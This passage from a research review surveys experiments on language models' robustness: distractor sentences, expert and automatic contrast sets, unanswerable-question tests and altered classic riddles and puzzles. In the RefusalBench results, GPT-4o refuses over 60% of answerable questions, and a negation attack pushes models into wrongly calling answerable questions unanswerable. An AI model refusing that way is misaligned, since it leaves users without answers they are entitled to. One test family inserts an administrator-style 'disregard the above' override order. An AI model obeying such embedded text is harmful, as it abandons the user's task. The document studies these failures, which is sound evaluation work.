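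The distractor can also go among the answer options. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, automatically replaced one wrong option in each item of RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, with an option from an unrelated question. They had screened 8,372 such options to find ones that models tend to choose regardless of the question. When the new option was "A, B and C", RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 29.7%. Twenty people who answered a small sample of items scored 90% on the originals and 94% on the altered ones.

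The lowest figure is partly due to the models' design. They scored each option without access to the other three, so they could not check "A, B and C" against the options it referred to. A full sentence about the end of a movie, which does not refer to other options, lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy only to 79.8%.

### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested distractors on larger models and on arithmetic. Their dataset, GSM-IC, adds one sentence from a template to each of 100 school problems. For example, a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets gains a sentence about how far her neighbour rides to the bus station. Reasoning step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95.0% of the original problems but 72.4% of 4,000 altered versions.

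As with AddSent, the added sentence did more harm when it resembled the original text. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. The size of the added number made less difference. Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when it was similar to the other numbers and 74.6% when it was not.

Codex made two different errors on one of the problems, depending on the style of prompt. Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, Codex treated the 10 months as Maria's own interval and answered $960. This is overstability, because it confused the neighbour with Maria. With another style, it did not use the 10 but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and answered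 $96. This error is closer to oversensitivity, since the added sentence disrupted the calculation without contributing to it.

### A graduate economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment of this kind. It uses 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but does not change the answer or the method of solution. Thirty-eight models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, five times each, producing 45,402 scored answers.

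The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7, 95% interval 7.6 to 17.6). Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, had average overall accuracy and gained 0.2 points, well within its margin of error. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate model overall, at 79%, and among the least affected. In general, though, accuracy on the original problems did not predict the loss, which ranged from 2 to 23 points among the strongest models.

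Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because three groups of models lost similar numbers of points. The last column below shows each group's loss as a share of the answers it originally got right.

| Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
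| 16 that can reason but did not here | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

On this measure, the models that reason by default lost about half as much as those that cannot. A model can lose only answers it would otherwise get right, and in about a fifth of the model-problem pairs, the model never solved the original problem. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of scale, and five models in the last group are too few to settle the question. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems with distractors, found that reasoning gave partial protection. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while standard models lost up to 41, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens.

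The replies showed few signs of the errors. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose conclusion followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models also rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier than the originals on a ten-point scale, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

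### School mathematics at five levels of intensity

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies seven families of edits, at up to five levels of strength, to the 100 school problems that underlie GSM-Symbolic. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed automatic checks, including 605 with irrelevant sentences and 737 with on-topic padding. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems and its "stability" under the six label-preserving families. Stability is accuracy weighted toward the items whose text changed most.

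| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| On-topic padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

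The paper gives no confidence intervals. With only 100 underlying problems, a score near 95% has a margin of error of roughly four points, so o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show no clear loss from either irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points from each. Its accuracy fell below 80% of the original at the gentlest level of irrelevant sentences, but only at the third level of padding. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, was unaffected by either, so resistance does not simply increase with general ability.

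All four models did worse when the edit added conflicting instructions, but these failures are harder to interpret. At the highest levels, the added text is written as an administrator's order to override the task. The gold answer stays the same, but the order is in the same message as the problem, and a person who read "disregard the above" might reasonably obey it.

With distractors added, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score stayed about the same on the school mathematics exam, but it was among the 37 models that did worse on the economics exam. Resistance to distractors on easy problems therefore does not necessarily carry over to hard ones. Difficulty does not fully explain the difference, though, because within the economics exam the loss was 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and 6.1 on those rated hardest. The gap is partly due to the models having fewer correct answers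 to lose on the hard problems.

### Does a distracted model reason badly?

A solver may reasonably look for a use for an added sentence, because exam problems seldom contain unnecessary facts. Shi and colleagues tested this indirectly by telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost to the added sentences, but the same instruction did not improve accuracy on ordinary school problems. Some of the errors therefore seem to have come from assuming that everything in a problem matters. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, solve fewer problems.

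This matters for the economics exam, because Akimitsu reports no test with human readers. Graduate students might lose several points too. Some red herrings might even have changed the correct answer, and outsiders cannot easily check because the problems are available only on request. But such invalid problems are unlikely to explain the whole effect. If an invalid red herring turned every previously correct answer into an apparent error, accuracy on a typical problem would fall by about 59 points. An average loss of 12.3 points would then require about 13 of the 60 problems to be invalid.

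Length is another possible cause, since models may do worse on longer inputs whatever the extra text contains. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers can test a third version of each item with neutral filler of the same length as the distractor. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a control, with filler taken from unrelated books. If a model scores 90% on the original items, 87% with filler and 75% with distractors, length accounts for 3 of the 15 points lost and content for the other 12.

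The available comparisons suggest that the content of added material matters more than its amount. *MUDDLE* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini either on-topic documents that did not contain the answer or random documents of the same length. The on-topic documents lowered its score more than the random ones, which hardly affected it, but the effect was small and varied between models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. *Back to the Question* (2026) ran a similar test with pictures, replacing each irrelevant picture with a black one of the same size. Content accounted for 69% to 81% of the loss, depending on the model.

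Neither of the two recent exams has a version with neutral filler added. In the economics exam, the red herring added a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226 words, so length is unlikely to account for much of the 12-point drop. In the school mathematics study, the padding was on topic, so GPT-4o mini's lower scores could come from length, content or both.

Filler does not settle the question of relevance, because readers can dismiss it at a glance. To settle it, people have to answer the same altered items as the models. Jia and Liang made this comparison with their random distractors, which lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the models' scores by nearly 29. Reasonable misreading can't easily explain a gap that large.

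A wrong answer to an altered problem does not prove that the model cannot solve it. Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions from Codex for each altered problem. At least one solution was correct for 99.7% of the problems, and a majority vote raised accuracy to 88.1%. Codex could usually find the right solution, but not reliably. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial problems in which they controlled every distractor, and found that distractors affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. Mistaking an irrelevant sentence for a relevant one could explain a wrong choice of steps, but would not by itself cause arithmetic errors.

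## Experiments with small edits that change the answer

Typos, paraphrases and distractors leave the correct answer unchanged, so researchers cannot use them to detect a model that answers "1932" from memory. For this reason, they also test models with small edits that change the answer.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary tests miss shortcuts because the test items have the same gaps as the training items. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in pairs where one sentence contradicts the other, but almost never in pairs where one follows from the other. A model can therefore treat "cat" as a sign of contradiction. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test items, so the test contains hardly any items that would expose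 this rule.

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane. Each point is an item, and a winding line separates the items with one label from those with the other. If the collection has no points in some regions, a much simpler line can separate the remaining points just as well. Nobody can fill every gap in a language dataset, so they take one test item at a time and add a few items close to it, mostly on the other side of the true line. Formally, a contrast set is a sample from

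{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where x is the original item, x′ an edited version, y′ the correct label of x′, and d a distance. Theory has no good candidate for d in text, and Gardner and colleagues leave it to experts to judge which edits are small and what the new label is.

Researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets that they knew well and, in most cases, had created. One example comes from MATRES, a dataset that tests the order of events. The original sentence reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so the picking came first. The edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. A model that uses a shortcut based only on the other words will give the same answer for both versions, so it will get one of them wrong.

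The experts did not run a model while writing the edits, because they did not want to tailor them to one model's weaknesses. Writing edits without a model also avoids the selection problem of attack programs that keep only successful edits. Most edits took one to three minutes each. Gardner and colleagues do not call their items adversarial examples, since they use that term only for edits that keep the gold answer.

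They tested one strong model of the time on each of the ten datasets, and every model scored lower on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On four datasets, members of the team also answered items that others had edited. The table shows results for those four datasets and two others, each in the dataset's usual measure.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
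|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | – | – |
| DROP | Arithmetic and comparison over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | – | – |

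People scored almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so the model's drop there probably reflects a real weakness. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop could come from edits that made items harder or unclear.

The model's score fell most on DROP, which had no human comparison. Some of the DROP edits add a step of reasoning, which should make a question harder for anyone, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall. The model scored 67.5 on the questions with added steps and only 47.3 on those where the experts had changed the order of events.

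The contrast set for grammatical analysis exposed a fault that an ordinary test would probably have missed. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks". If "great urgency" replaces "local US commanders", the phrase modifies "demanded" instead. A program that scored about 96% on a standard test of sentence structure got both versions right in only 17% of such pairs. It seems to have learned which of the two words a "with" phrase usually modifies, without using the words that follow "with".

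### Edits made by programs

Gardner and colleagues doubt that programs can make most label-changing edits, because working out the new answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Three automatic methods avoid this problem in different ways.

In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) derive new questions from answers they already know. If the answer to "What color is the rose?" is "red", then the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be "yes". Their program extracts such implications from SQuAD and from VQA, a set of questions about pictures. For the bridge item, it might generate the question "What opened in 1932?", whose answer is "the bridge". People judged the generated questions well formed and valid.

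Ho and colleagues class this method as label-changing because "yes" is a different gold answer from "red", but the rose stays the same colour. The method therefore tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether the model detects a change in the facts. A model that has memorized the rose's colour could pass without using the picture.

Schlegel and colleagues used football reports in which the edits change the facts. Their program starts with a plan, such as a report with two goals in which the one scored from farther away must no longer count after the edit. It fills in players, distances and times, then turns each event into a sentence using 25 basic templates and 230 grammar rules. Because the program generates the whole report from the plan, the researchers know the correct answer before and after the edit. The edits add phrases such as "almost", "couldn't", "was prevented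 from" and "lacked the nerve to".

Their score uses the control versions, which lack the edited sentence:

DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|

Here B⁺, I⁺ and C⁺ are the sets of items that the model answers correctly in the original, edited and control versions. Twelve models from 2020 or earlier averaged 19%, and the best result for any model and training set was 40%. People correctly answered 87% of a sample of 100 edited items. Models did worst on adverbs such as "almost" (14%) and best on explicit negation (26%).

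Such adverbs appear in 5% to 22% of the passages in the four training datasets, but the models rarely needed them to answer correctly. Schlegel and colleagues read 647 questions whose answer was near such an adverb and found only one where the adverb affected the answer. In another 4%, the adverb should have affected the answer, but the gold answer did not reflect it.

Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, keep the passage and change the question so that it requires different reasoning. One of their questions is which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric.

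1. **Break the question into steps.** A model writes: (1) when was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded; (2) when was Art Euphoric founded; (3) which was first of #1 and #2.
2. **Change a step by rule.** A program replaces step 3 with "the difference of #1 and #2". Other rules turn "highest" into "lowest", delete a step, or add a yes-or-no comparison at the end.
3. **Write the new question.** Another model turns the steps back into a question, here how many years after the one gallery the other was founded.
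4. **Compute the new answer.** Some rules supply it directly. If "which is larger" becomes "which is smaller", the answer is the other candidate. Otherwise, a question-answering model answers each step that needs the passage, and the program does the arithmetic.

This produced 61,231 new items from the DROP dataset, 8,488 from HotpotQA and 2,450 from IIRC. Most of the items are similar, because 92% of those from DROP just add a yes-or-no comparison, such as "Was it more than two?"

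Crowd workers accepted 85% to 90% of the sampled items, depending on the dataset. On DROP, they accepted 97% of the added comparisons but only 55% of the items that replaced the last step with a different operation. The sample contained similar numbers of common and rare edits, and workers accepted the common ones more often, so the 85% for DROP understates the quality of the full set. Weighting each kind of edit by how often it occurs gives about 96%.

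TASE, a model built for DROP, scored 83.5 F1 on the original questions and 65.9 on the edited ones that crowd workers had accepted, so faulty questions do not fully explain the lower score. These figures exclude yes-or-no questions, which DROP does not contain.

### A contrast set written by a language model

Language models can now write edits with more varied wording than rule-based methods can. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, took 1,500 SNLI test items, 500 for each of the three labels, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the second sentence of each item twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. The 3,000 edits took 90 minutes, while an expert spending three minutes on each would need 150 hours.

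Lin checked 10% of the edits by hand and reports that this confirmed the labels, but gives no error rate. The rate matters because the effect was small. ELECTRA-small, a model from 2020, scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on the edits. If its true accuracy had stayed at 89%, wrong labels on about 7% of the edits could have produced the lower score. Lin's sample of 300 would then have contained about 20 errors, which a careful reader should have noticed, so at least some of the drop is probably real.

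The table compares the five ways of making label-changing items.

| Source | Who or what makes the edit | Size | Variety | Are the new gold answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Experts | 150 to 994 items per dataset | Whatever the expert thinks the dataset should test | People scored 73% to 94% on four datasets |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Program | Generated from two datasets | Questions implied by an answer | People judged them valid |
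| Schlegel and colleagues | Program | 4,200 items, each in three versions | Six kinds of modifier, football only | Known from the plan; people scored 87% |
| Geva and colleagues | Program with several models | 2,450 to 61,231 items per dataset | Six kinds of rule, very unequal in number | 85% to 90% of the sampled items |
| Lin | Language model | 3,000 items | Free rewording, six label changes | 10% checked, no rate given |

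The human scores in the last column are not error rates, since people also make mistakes on valid items.

### Edits that remove the answer

Deleting the bridge's opening date from the passage changes the gold answer to "cannot be answered". SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 extension of SQuAD, brought unanswerable questions into reading comprehension on a large scale. Its successors created unanswerable questions by editing the passage or writing new questions.

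*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to six kinds of defect. For example, a passage may leave out the name of a chief executive, give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or never mention the "Mars division" named in the question. The edits come in three strengths. A model should refuse to answer at the medium and high strengths, but at the low strength a competent reader can still work out the answer. The low-strength edits are therefore label-preserving, and they can be used to detect a model that refuses everything.

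Four language models each wrote edits and then checked all of them, and an edit was kept only if all four approved it. This strict rule was needed because, on one of the two tests, the models approved 91% of their own edits and 82% of one another's. A person then read 180 edits from each finished test and accepted 93.1% of those that used one passage and 88.3% of those that used several documents.

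Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-passage test, correctly refusing 73.0% of the items that called for refusal. On the multi-document test it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These losses are too large for faulty edits to explain. But a refusal counts as correct only if the model also names the right kind of defect, so a model that refuses but calls a contradiction an ambiguity gets no credit. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, but it named the right defect in only 54.1% of its refusals. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

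Muhamed and colleagues started the single-passage test from 100 questions that all their leading models had answered correctly, so a failure is unlikely to come from the difficulty of the original question. However, the models may have known some of the answers from training. A model that still answers 1932 after the date is deleted from the passage gives a true answer but breaks the instruction to use the passage.

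A harsher way to remove the answer is to delete every noun. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (November 2026) did this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with MNLI and with ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. In earlier studies, people found many items without their nouns difficult or impossible to label. This study nevertheless scores models on the original labels, so a high score means a model still gives the old answer when much of the evidence for it is gone.

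The measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 · (s_edited − c) / (s_original − c)

Here, s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 65% keeps 56% of its above-chance performance. Seven large language models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, although these figures are based on only 400 items per task.

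Memorized test items could explain the high figures on MNLI, which is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of this in the training data of the two models whose data are public. They then built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on new items written in MNLI's style than on new items without its usual cues, such as a "not" that signals contradiction. With function words removed instead, the advantage reversed. This is strong evidence that the models rely on shortcuts, since none of them could have memorized the new items.

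The study also corrects for a shift towards a single answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. The correction makes sense for measuring how much information the model still uses. But a careful reader who can't tell what two sentences are about might well label most pairs "neutral". If the models shifted towards that label, the correction also removes some reasonable caution.

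### Two tests from September 2026

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a contrast set on abuse of women in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. A program wrote the 416 comments, most of them in pairs with opposite labels. In one pair, a comment saying that a woman "was called" a certain slur is labeled misogynistic, while a comment saying that it is wrong to call a woman by that slur is not. Exactly half the comments that contain a slur are labeled misogynistic, so a model that looks only for slurs does no better than chance on them.

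A frontier language model, which Yadav and Bhardwaj do not name, labelled all 416 comments correctly, but it had helped to write the test, and they call its score an optimistic ceiling. The comments come from 40 sentence patterns, and the model labelled each pattern once, so the perfect score represents 40 decisions.

Some of those decisions are also debatable. The model marked three patterns as borderline, including two that report a slur without condemning it. A reader unfamiliar with the test's design might well interpret a statement that a woman "was called" the slur as a complaint on her behalf. Still, the result shows that a strong model can apply the distinction consistently when it has information about what is being tested.

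Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) found a much less even result with smaller models (*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*). They used questions that require several facts, such as which of two films has the older director. One kind of edit changes a fact in the evidence, such as a year of birth. The other changes only what the question asks for.

The models did not write answers in this experiment. Chu and colleagues gave them two ready-made continuations, one that fits the original input and one that fits the edited input, and compared how probable each was:

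f(y | x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log p(next token of y | x and the tokens before it)

Averaging over the length |y| keeps longer continuations from losing merely because they are longer. A model passes an item only if it gives the original continuation a higher score under the original input and the edited continuation a higher score under the edited input. A model that always gave the same continuation the higher score would get one of the two inputs right on every item but would not pass any items.

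Across three open models without further training (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B), the pass rate was 98.2% when the evidence changed but 49.5% when the question changed. The models nearly always followed a changed fact, but often favoured the same line of reasoning for both questions. Training on such pairs raised the pass rate for changed questions to 84.4%.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the choices differ in difficulty. After a change in the evidence, the model chooses between two versions of a single step, and the right one largely repeats the edited fact. After a change in the question, it chooses between two whole chains of reasoning, both of which the evidence supports. When the same three models wrote their own reasoning on unedited questions, 81.4% of their answers were correct, so the 49.5% rate does not mean that they answer half of such questions wrongly.

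### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model may fail on an edited item because the edit made the item harder, because the model failed to detect the edit, or because it detected the edit but reasoned badly about it.

Human scores, control versions and edits that simplify a question all help with the first possibility. When Geva and colleagues deleted a step from DROP questions, TASE's score fell by almost 50 points, even though answering the new questions required only some of the original steps. Clumsy wording, as in "How many adult population does Cunter have?", may have contributed, but UnifiedQA, a general-purpose model, did at least as well on these questions as on the originals.

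The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested were evidently not just confused by the new words in the edited items, because their errors usually repeated the original answer. When a model answered the original and the control correctly but the edited version wrongly, it gave the original answer 82% of the time. The reports in the test mention about eleven names on average, so a model that picked a wrong name at random would give the original answer about a tenth of the time, or somewhat more often if it considered only goal scorers.

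That count doesn't show whether a model skipped "almost" or noticed it and decided that the goal counted anyway. A follow-up question, such as "Did Naomi Daniel score?", would help to show which happened. The count also doesn't help with the slur pairs, because they have only two labels, so every wrong answer is an old-answer error.

### Passing by learning the cue

A model can also pass by learning which words mark the edit. Schlegel and colleagues trained BERT on 12,000 football items in their original and edited versions, and its score rose from 13% to 98%. The test reports used different basic templates from the training reports, but the same program generated both, using the same kinds of edit. Part of the skill was specific to that program, because a version of BERT that could not see the question's words still answered 28% of the edited items correctly, compared with 5% for random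 guessing.

A classifier can do well on the slur test by using a few cues. Yadav and Bhardwaj trained a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences, and hid the slurs from it. It correctly labelled 93% of the comments that contained slurs and both comments in 82% of the pairs, relying mainly on words such as *galat* ("wrong").

Testing on edits from another source is a better check. Geva and colleagues trained TASE on their automatic edits, and its score on new edits of the same kinds rose from 54.8 to 66.5. Its score on the DROP questions that experts had edited for Gardner and colleagues rose from 60.4 to 61.1, which was not a significant change. Lin's training had a clearer benefit, raising accuracy on a second set of edits from 85.0% to 87.9%, but Gemini had written both sets.

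Gardner and colleagues provide no contrast sets for training, because these could give a model new shortcuts.

Training on unanswerable questions seems to have made some models reply "unanswerable" too often. Ho and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that uses negation to make models trained on SQuAD 2.0 give this reply to questions that the passage still answers. A test made only of unanswerable questions would miss this error, because "unanswerable" would always be the correct reply.

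## Experiments with altered versions of well-known problems

When a model gives the old answer to an edited question, it may have overlooked the edit or memorized the original. Expert contrast sets can't easily separate these causes, because nobody knows which of their items were in a model's training data. Researchers testing for memorization therefore start from famous puzzles and riddles, which probably appear many times in the training data with their solutions. They change a detail so that the usual solution is wrong, then check whether the model still gives it.

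*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The answer is no, because each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their counts would have to differ by a multiple of 3 at the start, and no two of these do. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

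The altered puzzle is much easier than the original, so if a model solves the original but fails the altered version, it is probably not because the altered version is too difficult.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

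They gave each of the 60 items to nine models ten times, asking for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, and its grades agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. By contrast, 100 people recruited through Princeton University, who answered six items each, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

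These scores count any answer that resolves the problem logically as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per item, but found that some items had other good ones. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday, stayed the rest of the night and left that morning. Under the stricter rule, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models still did worse on the altered riddles.

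The human participants' score of 80.5% is good evidence that most of the altered riddles are clear enough to answer. It is weaker evidence that people resist a remembered solution, because the study excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday might also mention the horse in the altered version, where the cowboy leaves on Monday.

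To measure how well each model had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly, and its accuracy on both versions.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
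| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. A model with a 50% chance of solving the altered version would therefore fall to about 43%. General ability can't explain this, since a more able model should do better on both versions.

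Yet a model can recall a riddle without using its solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled equally many riddles, but Claude lost the most points of any model and Gemini the fewest. Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently could recall the tricks and usually detected that they no longer applied.

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved a trick or some other non-literal reading. Some of these errors may use a new trick instead of repeating the original one, so the figure doesn't measure exactly how often the models gave the original riddle's answer.

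Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long replies kept timing out. They left the other models at their default settings, so any that reasons by default may have had an advantage.

### Altered logic puzzles

For *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand. In one variant of the puzzle about measuring water with jugs, one jug already contains the required four litres, so no pouring is necessary. Models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 was the most accurate at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%).

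Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute many of the errors to "phantom recall", in which a model repeats a memorized solution that no longer fits. They don't report how often the wrong answer was the original puzzle's answer, but some replies are hard to explain in any other way. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man should choose the room with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the riddle is changed to say three days, one model still chooses the lions and claims they would be dead or too weak to hurt him, apparently to justify the memorized answer.

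Other errors are more excusable. In another puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the probability that at least two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, they "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. The new phrase makes little sense, because a random pick requires more than one option. One model's response included the explanation that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and gave the answer 3/4, as a person might well do.

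A few gold answers are also debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur, and the gold answer is that the dog is bald. The scoring guide rejects the answer that the river is frozen, even though it admits that this is plausible, because it compares replies only with the gold answer. (The puzzle does mention a hot day, which favours the bald dog.)

### Monty Hall with the answer reversed

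In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, because it hides the car with probability 2/3.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, reversed the answer by changing the prize. The doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The host does not know that this sheep is special. He picks at random among the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and opens one, and it turns out to be the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely cases:

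- The contestant first chose the special sheep. The host then has to reveal the ordinary one, so this case contributes 1/3.
- The contestant first chose the car. The host reveals either sheep with equal chance, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- The contestant first chose the ordinary sheep. The host would have had to reveal the special one, so this case is ruled out.

The chance that the special sheep is behind the first door is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several of the 16 model configurations answered "switch", but Avena and colleagues do not say how many.

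This is only one problem, and it is harder than the altered riddles. A model could also answer "switch" because it made a mistake while working through the probabilities, so the wrong answer is weaker evidence of recall here than in the lions case.

The same study includes several classic paradoxes retold as different stories with the same mathematical structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on these label-preserving versions. Recognizing a famous problem therefore seems to raise accuracy if its solution still applies and lower it otherwise. Some of the stronger models still named the original problem, so the retellings did not fully disguise it.

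### Questions that contradict the original

*LastingBench* directly measures how often models give the old answer. On contradictory HotpotQA questions, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40% of the time, and the rates for the other models ranged from 13% for DeepSeek-V3 to 37% for Qwen2.5-32B. On MultiFieldQA, where each question comes with a single document, the rates ranged from 2% for GPT-4o to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B.

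One result in the same paper fits poorly with its claim that memory causes these errors. Given the original HotpotQA questions without any passage, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave the exact answer most often (41% and 39%), so they had probably memorized the most. But they also had the lowest old-answer rates of the eight models tested, 18% and 13%. As with Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, models that have memorized equally many answers can differ greatly in how often they wrongly give them.

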